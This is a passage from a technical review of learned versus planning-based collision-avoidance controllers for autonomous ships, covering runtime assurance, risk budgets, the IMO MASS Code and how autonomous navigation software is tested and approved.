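Some methods without RL offer a similar benefit. *Avoidance of an unexpected obstacle without reinforcement learning* (Join and Fliess, 2025) describes a form of predictive control that steered a simulated car around obstacles and needs no model of the car. The method handled random disturbances very well and required little computation. However, a simple simulated car is much easier to control than a ship.

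### How good are the opponents?

Model predictive control (MPC) is the most common serious alternative to RL. It plans and replans like the predictive safety filter, but it steers the ship to its goal itself instead of correcting an agent's commands.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning based Integrated Decision Making and Control* (Lin, Szenher and colleagues, 2024) compared six RL methods with MPC and with artificial potential fields, in which the goal attracts the boat and obstacles repel it. The simulated boats had to cope with wind, waves and imperfect laser measurements. Each method had 100 tests at each of six levels, which ranged from three boats in open water to five boats among four buoys.

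Most of the RL methods were safer than both alternatives, especially in the complicated tests. With five boats and four buoys, the best RL method was also faster, averaging 22.8 seconds per journey compared with 33.6 for MPC. But one older RL method failed every test with three or four buoys.

The MPC controller in this comparison was at a considerable disadvantage because it looked only five control steps ahead and chose from 25 combinations of thrust changes. The best RL agent could choose any thrust change within the limits and had learned to estimate how each choice would affect the rest of the journey. RL beat this version of MPC, but a stronger planner might have done much better.

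*Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions* (Lee, 2026) shows how much the design of an MPC planner can matter. Lee simulated a 320-metre tanker on a 34-kilometre route with 8, 12 or 16 moving ships and several stationary obstacles. A voyage counted as a success if the tanker arrived in time without entering another vessel's safety zone, which typically reached about a kilometre from that vessel's centre.

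Lee's simplest planner only required a minimum distance from other ships. The next one took the tanker's turning circle into account. It chose in advance which side to pass each ship on, and made sure that the tanker could still escape with a hard turn to that side. The full planner considered both sides for each of the four nearest ships, which gives 16 combinations. It calculated a ten-minute plan for each combination and normally followed the one that scored best.

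| MPC planner | 8 moving ships | 12 moving ships | 16 moving ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance only | 40% | 31% | 20% |
| Turning circle, one side per ship | 76% | 77% | 65% |
| Turning circle, 16 combinations | 99% | 97% | 86% |

The figures are success rates over 100 voyages. An RL agent that succeeded on 60 percent of the voyages with 16 moving ships would do far better than the first planner but much worse than the third. All three planners use MPC, so a report that RL "beat MPC" is, by itself, weak evidence of how good RL is.

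Some studies do not compare reinforcement learning with traditional methods. Zhao, Yu and Fu, in *A Comparative Study of Reinforcement Learning-based Collision Avoidance*, tested PPO agents with six reward designs and left that comparison to future work. Their agents faced only one other ship at a time, a simple encounter that a hand-written rule should handle well, yet the share of collision-free tests ranged from 87 to 98 percent.

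A planner can also do better than RL alone in a waterway with little room to manoeuvre. In one simulation in *Safety Aware Autonomous Path Planning Using Model Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2023), vessels had to pass a row of berthed ships. The PPO agent avoided the first three obstacles but failed at the fourth, where the gap was too narrow. A planner without learning got through but passed dangerously close to some obstacles. A combination of planning and RL got through with more clearance.

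A larger test with cars supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) compares MPC, PPO and a combination of the two at simulated intersections, with 3,000 episodes each. MPC alone succeeded more often than PPO alone, but their collision rates did not differ significantly. The combination, in which RL suggests a speed and MPC works out how to drive, had 21 percent fewer collisions than MPC alone and 26 percent fewer than PPO alone.

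### Does a ship need a faster answer?

A trained policy usually calculates commands much faster than a planner. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on a model car's small onboard computer, the network took 0.206 milliseconds to calculate a command and the MPC controller took 13.2 milliseconds, 64 times as long.

Thirteen milliseconds may matter for a racing car, but a large ship moving at 8 metres per second covers only about 10 centimetres in that time. Lee's planner makes a new plan every second. With 16 moving ships around, it calculates all 16 options in 1.7 milliseconds on average and in less than 4 milliseconds in the worst case.

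These times come from a desktop processor with 24 cores, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional ship. But even when calculating plans one at a time, Lee's computer took about half a millisecond per plan. At that rate, the 1,024 combinations for ten ships would take about half a second, or somewhat longer because each calculation would include more ships. Computing time is therefore a weak reason to choose RL for a large ship, though it may still matter for a small boat with a cheap processor.

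### A planner for traffic and shallow water

Lee's planner works only in open water. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method that also keeps the ship out of shallow water. The method uses no learning and, like the mask in *Sim2Sea*, builds on velocity obstacles.

The method treats each possible velocity as a point on a map, with eastward speed on one axis and northward speed on the other. Each ship that is due to come too close blocks a wedge-shaped region of the map. If the COLREGs require a turn to starboard, the planner allows only velocities to the right of the wedge. Otherwise it picks the side of the wedge that better suits the current velocity.

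Each ship thus contributes one straight line that the velocity must not cross. Together with the speed limit, the lines enclose a region without dents or holes, in which a computer can find the best point very quickly. The planner solves

minimize ‖v − v_ref‖ subject to Av ≤ b

Here v is the new velocity, v_ref is the velocity the ship would take without traffic, and A and b describe the lines.

Suppose two ships 6 kilometres apart approach each other head-on, each at 10 metres per second, and the planner requires a clearance of 500 metres. The wedge extends about 4.8 degrees on either side of the direct line. For a northbound ship, the nearest permitted velocity has an eastward component of 1.7 metres per second, which is a turn to starboard of about 10 degrees at almost the same speed.

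The planner widens the wedges to allow for errors, within known limits, in the other ships' measured positions and velocities. It represents shallow water as circles, which it treats like stationary ships. A separate program chooses circles that cover every point of a grid over the shallow area, while aiming to use few circles and block little deep water. In one example, four circles covered an irregular shoal and blocked extra water equal to about a third of the shoal's area. A finer choice of centres reduced this to 23 percent.

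Patil and colleagues simulated two encounters near shallow water. In the first, the ship met one vessel head-on and came no closer than 552 metres. In the second, another vessel also crossed from starboard, and the closest distance was 597 metres. The ship obeyed the COLREGs and avoided the shallow water both times, but its route was about 12 percent longer than the straight line. Decisions took about 0.65 milliseconds on average and always less than 6. By contrast, Wu and colleagues call velocity-obstacle methods "computationally inefficient" in their survey.

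Two simulated encounters are very little evidence of how often the method fails, and Patil and colleagues did not compare it with RL or any other planner. The method doesn't provide a hard guarantee either. A ship changes its velocity gradually, so it may still be inside a forbidden wedge while it turns. If no permitted velocity exists, the planner commands a stop, which takes time and may leave the ship in another ship's path. Choosing one side for each ship can also rule out the only safe route. This may matter in heavy traffic, where Lee's planner with fixed sides failed much more often than the one that tried both.

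Still, the method handles several ships, the COLREGs, measurement errors and shallow water in one calculation, and an engineer can see which line ruled out a particular velocity. It is much harder to trace why a neural network made a choice. Meyer and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that nobody can interpret the huge number of parameters in these networks, and that this holds back their acceptance in safety-critical uses.

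### Manoeuvres nobody specified

In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, several boats approached the same narrow passage between buoys. The boats nearest the passage went first while others slowed down and waited. The last boat went around the buoys instead. The reward contained no rule about queues, so the agents had learned this behaviour themselves.

Planners can find unexpected manoeuvres too. On one voyage with 16 moving ships, Lee's planner changed its combination of passing sides 26 times, although nobody had programmed when to use each one. But the planner can only choose from possibilities that its designer described, while an RL policy can also learn to cooperate, as in the queue. That may be an advantage in crowded water.

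But a manoeuvre that works in simulation may confuse a human crew. It may also work only while few ships use it, like the unusual routes that Pham and colleagues' agents learned in the Singapore Strait. An engineer would have to examine each new manoeuvre before relying on it.

### Where the argument holds

The case for RL is weakest when the policy steers alone. No other system corrects its mistakes, so the operator needs either a safety proof for the network itself or very strong evidence of a low collision rate. The ship studies provide neither, and they don't show that RL alone is safer than a good planner. An operator might still accept the risk for a small survey boat on an empty lake, where a collision would do little harm.

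The case for RL is much stronger when it proposes actions and a safety layer checks them. The proof then has to cover the layer and its assumptions, while the policy only has to be useful. RL seems well suited to proposing actions. In Pham and colleagues' study of anchorages, RL helped more ships reach their goals but hardly affected collisions, whereas the safety layer prevented most of them. Zhang and colleagues' agent, which also learned under uncertain measurements, followed the COLREGs more often with their new barrier filter than with an older one.

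This arrangement has drawbacks. Safety layers can prevent a ship from reaching its goal, and one of Vaaler and colleagues' filtered agents got stuck beside another ship and strayed several hundred metres from its path. The layer also has to work when the policy is bad, and the mask in *Sim2Sea* did not. A designer could put a planner under the same layer, so researchers still have to show that RL makes better proposals than the planner.

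RL needs no safety proof when designers use it only to test other controllers. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to make one ship's collision avoidance system fail by adding waypoints to two other ships' routes. Its reward favours chances to intercept the ship under test and discourages abrupt turns, which would make the scenario unrealistic.

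An agent with a memory of earlier observations caused collisions in 68 of 100 cases, compared with 58 for ordinary PPO and 54 for another RL algorithm. The difference from PPO could be due to chance. The system under test was also deliberately simple and could respond to only one ship at a time. Once trained, though, the agent can try to cause collisions from new starting positions and against other avoidance systems without a new search for each. An engineer can replay any collision it finds to confirm the fault, but as with other falsification methods, a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the system is safe.

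Designers could use RL in the same way to look for good manoeuvres. A policy might discover in simulation that a certain combination of slowing and turning resolves a difficult meeting of three ships. An engineer could then test the manoeuvre and add it to the short list of options in a safety layer such as the one Pham and colleagues wrote by hand. The ship would benefit from what the policy had learned without carrying the network.

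## How should learned controllers be used where failure costs lives?

A learned controller can steer a ship even if nobody has proved it safe, as long as a simpler system can take over before the controller's mistakes become dangerous. This approach, called *runtime assurance*, leaves engineers much less to prove, but somebody still has to decide how often the whole system may fail. Regulators currently want autonomous ships to be about as safe as conventional ones, and they mostly ask for risk assessments and tests as evidence.

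### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which has four parts.

| Part | Job | What engineers have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller | Steers in normal conditions | That it is useful |
| Fallback controller | Brings the ship to safety with a simple manoeuvre | That it works from every state in a known region |
| Monitor | Checks whether the ship could soon leave that region | That it never misses a departure |
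| Switching rule | Decides which controller steers | That it hands over in time |

The known region is the *recoverable region*, R. It contains every state from which the fallback controller can keep the ship safe. The RL policy keeps control only if

every state the ship could reach before the next check is in R

If the ship starts in R, it therefore either stays there until the next check or switches to the fallback while the fallback still works. Masks and filters apply the same idea to single commands, whereas Simplex temporarily stops the policy from controlling the ship.

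Engineers can retrain the policy without redoing the proof, because the proof doesn't depend on the network. Even a policy that chose its commands at random would be safe, although the ship might never reach its destination.

A fallback controller can be hard to verify in advance. A newer variant, Black-Box Simplex, instead checks each backup plan during the voyage and stores the last one that passed. This needs more computing on board, and the check is only as accurate as the model of the ship's motion.

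### One encounter, step by step

Suppose the container ship from Krasowski and Althoff's simulations is heading north at 8 metres per second. A ferry is approaching from the right in a marked lane, so the container ship has to give way, but its RL policy selects a manoeuvre that would take it across the ferry's path, ahead of the ferry.

The fallback controller brakes at the emergency rate of 0.24 metres per second squared and stops the ship at least 100 metres short of the lane. Its proof assumes that the ferry stays in the lane.

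The monitor checks the situation every 10 seconds. At worst, the policy could spend those 10 seconds accelerating by 0.048 metres per second every second. The ship would cover 82 metres and reach 8.48 metres per second, and it would then need 150 metres to stop. With the margin, the policy may keep control only if the lane is at least

82 + 150 + 100 = 332 metres

away. If the policy holds its speed, the encounter goes like this:

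| Time | Distance to the lane | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 500 m | The policy steers |
| 10 s | 420 m | The policy steers |
| 20 s | 340 m | The policy steers, with 8 metres to spare |
| 30 s | 260 m | The fallback takes over and brakes |
| 63 s | 127 m | The ship has stopped |

A more cautious policy would have kept control for longer. At 4 metres per second, the required distance is only 184 metres.

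The switching rule must also specify when the policy gets control back. Some Simplex designs never return it, which would leave this ship waiting long after the ferry had gone. But if the monitor applied the same test again, the policy would regain control as soon as the ship had nearly stopped. The policy could then move the ship forwards and trigger another handover. A sensible rule would return control only after the ferry has passed.

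A current of half a metre per second would carry the waiting ship into the lane in about four minutes, so the fallback controller has to hold the ship's position or turn it away from the lane.

### What if no safe fallback remains?

The guarantee ends when the ship leaves the recoverable region. That should never happen if the assumptions hold, but they can fail in several ways.

- **A late detection.** The sensors first pick up a small boat 80 metres ahead, when the ship needs 133 metres to stop.
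- **An unexpected manoeuvre.** The ferry leaves its lane and turns towards the stopped ship.
- **A mechanical fault.** An engine problem halves the braking force just as the fallback takes over at 260 metres. The ship now needs 267 metres to stop, so it ends up 7 metres inside the lane.

The controller must still choose an action. In the first case, full braking slows the ship from 8 to about 5 metres per second by impact, which removes 60 percent of its kinetic energy. Turning might avoid the boat completely, or it might expose the ship's side to another vessel.

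Outside R, the fallback has not been proven safer than the learned policy, which may even be better at swerving. The designer should therefore test both in such situations and decide in advance which one gets control. The ship should also alert its operator and warn the other vessel. Afterwards, engineers need to find out which assumption was wrong, even if nobody was hurt.

### How much risk is tolerable?

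No one can rule out all of these failures on a real ship, so safety engineers set a limit on how often they may occur. The limit is stricter when the consequences are worse.

In *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2023) want testing to reduce the probability of dangerous failures to an acceptable level that depends on the consequences. They work at DNV, a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and checks that ships meet them. They note that most people in the industry expect autonomous ships to be at least as safe as conventional ones, but that this is hard to turn into concrete requirements.

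Some industries set numerical limits on failure rates. The strictest level of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours for equipment that works continuously. By the 3/N rule, demonstrating this through testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years. Engineers therefore combine several layers of protection, each of which can be much less reliable than the combined system.

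Suppose an RL policy gets a ship into danger on one voyage in 100, and the fallback controller fails in one of every 1,000 such situations. If the failures are independent, the ship collides on one voyage in 100,000. Now suppose both controllers rely on the same radar, and on one voyage in 10,000 it misses a boat that the ship then hits. The total rises to about 11 collisions per 100,000 voyages, 10 of them caused by the radar. Making the policy ten times safer would lower the total only to 10.1, so the designer should improve the radar or add another sensor.

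An *assurance case* sets out the whole argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the container ship and the ferry lane, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback stops the ship before the lane | Mathematical proof | The ship brakes less strongly than the model predicts |
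| The ship can brake at 0.24 metres per second squared | Sea trials with full and empty holds | An engine fault |
| The sensors detect ferries in time | Trials in rain, fog and darkness | Weather worse than in the trials |
| The weather stays within the tested range | An operating limit and onboard instruments | A sudden storm |
| Ferries stay in their lane | Traffic records and continued monitoring | A new route or an emergency |

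The kinds of evidence in the table depend on one another. The proof in the first row is useless if the trials in the second were wrong. The operating limit restricts the ship to conditions that the trials covered, and monitoring lets the operator detect when the traffic has changed. An assurance case can still be mistaken, especially if it omits a hazard, but critics can see which claim to dispute.

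### What do regulators ask for?

The MASS Code, the IMO's safety code for autonomous ships, is voluntary for now. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The Code applies to cargo ships, so it doesn't cover passenger ferries.

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) contains the full text. The company seeking approval must agree with the ship's flag state (the country where it is registered) on exact criteria for matching the safety of a conventional ship. The text does not require a mathematical proof or a particular collision rate.

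Approval has five steps: a preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The company submits a risk assessment and a test plan. The plan must include incorrect and unexpected inputs, system faults and fallback states. Simulation can be part of the evidence but should not replace full-scale tests. Where the Code uses the word "prove" to define verification and validation, it means proof by testing and evaluation.

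Parts of the Code resemble the Simplex architecture. Each ship has an *operational envelope*, which describes the conditions in which it can operate safely. If the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a *fallback state* that the designers planned in advance. Depending on the risk, more than one independent fallback should be available at any time. If the ship can't stay within a fallback state either, a contingency plan takes effect. Designers have to assess the risks of each fallback state and demonstrate that it works, but don't have to verify it formally.

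The envelope could make narrow proofs more useful. The Code gives a limit on the number of ships within six nautical miles as an example of a traffic restriction. A designer whose proof covers only one other ship could set that limit at one. When a second ship came within that distance, the controlled ship would have to enter a fallback state that is safe with two ships nearby. This might work on a quiet coastal route, but in the Singapore Strait the ship would spend nearly all its time in fallback.

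The Code is neutral about technology and contains no separate rules for RL or neural networks. Several of its general rules would still affect a learned policy:

- **Explainability.** Software should be transparent and explainable "for all decision-making processes". If this means explaining why a network chose a particular turn, most RL policies would struggle to comply. The Code also describes the aim as giving staff an appropriate understanding of the technology and how its makers developed it, which good documentation might achieve.
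- **Updates.** Software changes that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can require a new survey. A retrained policy would probably qualify.
- **Records.** The ship has to log its automated decisions in enough detail to reconstruct what happened, and keep the data for at least 30 days.
- **Human control.** Every ship has a human master, on board or ashore, who can intervene. The override must be independent of the navigation system and work immediately.

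Human control is the hardest of these to rely on in a collision. If a remote operator needs three minutes to understand the situation, two ships meeting head-on at 8 metres per second each will be 2.9 kilometres closer by then, so even an override that works perfectly may come too late. The Code calls for "ample time" to take over, and an automatic fallback could provide some of it by slowing the ship.

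Classification societies add their own rules. In January 2025, DNV introduced a set of classifications for autonomous and remotely operated ships, aiming for "equivalent or higher safety compared to conventional vessels", as The Mover's *DNV launches class notations for autonomous shipping* (2025) reports. They cover navigation, engineering, operations and safety, and distinguish remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. DNV says the approach combines risk assessment with functional requirements. Flag and coastal states make the final decision on approval, according to IIMS's *DNV launches family of class notations on autonomous shipping*.

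Pedersen and colleagues list missing or faulty training data among the reasons a collision avoidance system could fail, and warn that such a system may fail in situations that human navigators find easy. They recommend large-scale simulation, sea trials and then a pilot phase with extra crew.

Approval can take a long time. The electric cargo ship Marit was built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, but in July 2026 it still had two people on board while it awaited final approval, according to Krogness in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*.

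Other companies use AI only to advise the crew. One such system, Orca AI, went from small trials to 100 ships at the shipping company Seaspan, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*. This is a cautious way to introduce learned software, but it protects the ship only if the officers keep their own lookout.

### What can 55 test scenarios show?

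MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (October 2026) reported on tests of a commercial navigation system against DNV's 55 benchmark scenarios. The tests took place in a simulator at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute.

The 55 scenarios combine five kinds of encounter: head-on, and crossing or overtaking as either the give-way or the stand-on ship. According to DNV, they cover the combinations with one, two or three other ships. If the order of the ships doesn't matter, there are 5, 15 and 35 of these respectively, for a total of 55.

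In each encounter, the two ships would collide if neither changed course or speed. Pedersen and colleagues intended these scenarios for quick "pre-screening" of basic functions. If a system fails any scenario, its developers should fix it and start again. If it passes, the testers should use a program that generates variations, because a small change in speed or position can cause a failure.

MARIN also tested VOYAGER AI in dense recorded traffic, close to shore, among fishing vessels and in random encounters. It scored the system on safety, compliance with the COLREGs and operational performance. But MarineLink doesn't report the scores, the number of collisions or how many of the 55 scenarios the system passed. The headline says Robosys, the maker, "validates" its software, whereas the article describes a testbed that will be able to validate such systems "once mature". MARIN's *Autonomy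 testbed for USVs* (2026) calls the testbed a proof of concept and a step towards certification.

Even a perfect score on the 55 scenarios would not establish a collision rate. If they were a random sample of real encounters, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. But the designers chose them to cover the rules, not at random, so even that bound doesn't apply. The simulator results also can't show how well the ship's real sensors would detect other vessels.

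Researchers have started developing harder test scenarios. *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* reconstructs encounters from real accidents, including some in which ships changed speed or could not strictly apply the rules. These scenarios should reveal weaknesses that a standard crossing test would miss, but they are not a random sample either.

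It is unclear whether VOYAGER AI uses RL, so the trial is not evidence for or against RL. MarineLink doesn't mention RL. Robosys Automation's *VOYAGER AI High Speed Autonomy Trials In Stiletto Program* calls the system "explainable". Uncrewed Systems' *AI boosts collision tests* reports that the system's developers used simulation and virtual copies of vessels, but developers use simulation both to train RL policies and to test hand-written rules.

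### Measuring safety on the road

Driverless cars have driven far enough for their makers to measure accident rates directly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, publishes analyses comparing its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers.

Suppose an analysis of this kind covered 300 million miles and found that driverless cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This would be strong evidence of a benefit, even if it came from the company itself. People could see that benefit without a proof and without knowing exactly how the software makes its decisions.

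The figure would be less informative about the rarest accidents. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have only three or four fatal crashes in 300 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison.

A low crash rate can also coexist with a serious fault. If several of these cars drove into a closed section of freeway but hit nothing, the crash rate would not reveal the problem, because the incidents would not count as injury crashes.

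A regulator could then restrict the cars to city streets while the company worked on a fix. This would be reasonable, because good results on city streets are weak evidence that a car can handle a closed freeway.

### What carries over to ships?

A ship operator could copy the method but would have to wait much longer for results. Based on the European accident figures, a conventional ship has roughly one collision every 45 years, so 100 such ships would have about two a year. It would be encouraging if 100 autonomous ships had none in their first year, but 100 conventional ships would have an 11 percent chance of the same result.

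If autonomous ships had 80 percent fewer collisions than conventional ships, a fleet of 100 would have about 4 over ten years instead of about 22. That difference would be convincing, but the operator would probably have changed the software many times by then, so the early results might no longer apply to the version in use.

Measured rates therefore can't justify the first voyages of an autonomous ship. The justification has to come from proofs, simulations and sea trials, and the ship needs a crew on board while there is little evidence. The MASS Code allows for this by letting a flag state issue a provisional certificate for a limited area and period of testing.

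Operators can learn faster from near misses and handovers to the fallback controller, which are more common than collisions. If the fallback took over on one voyage in 200, a fleet making 200 voyages a day would record about one handover a day. These figures don't translate directly into a collision rate. But if handovers doubled within a month, the operator would know that the traffic, the sensors or the policy had changed, and could restrict the ships to easier routes until engineers found the cause.
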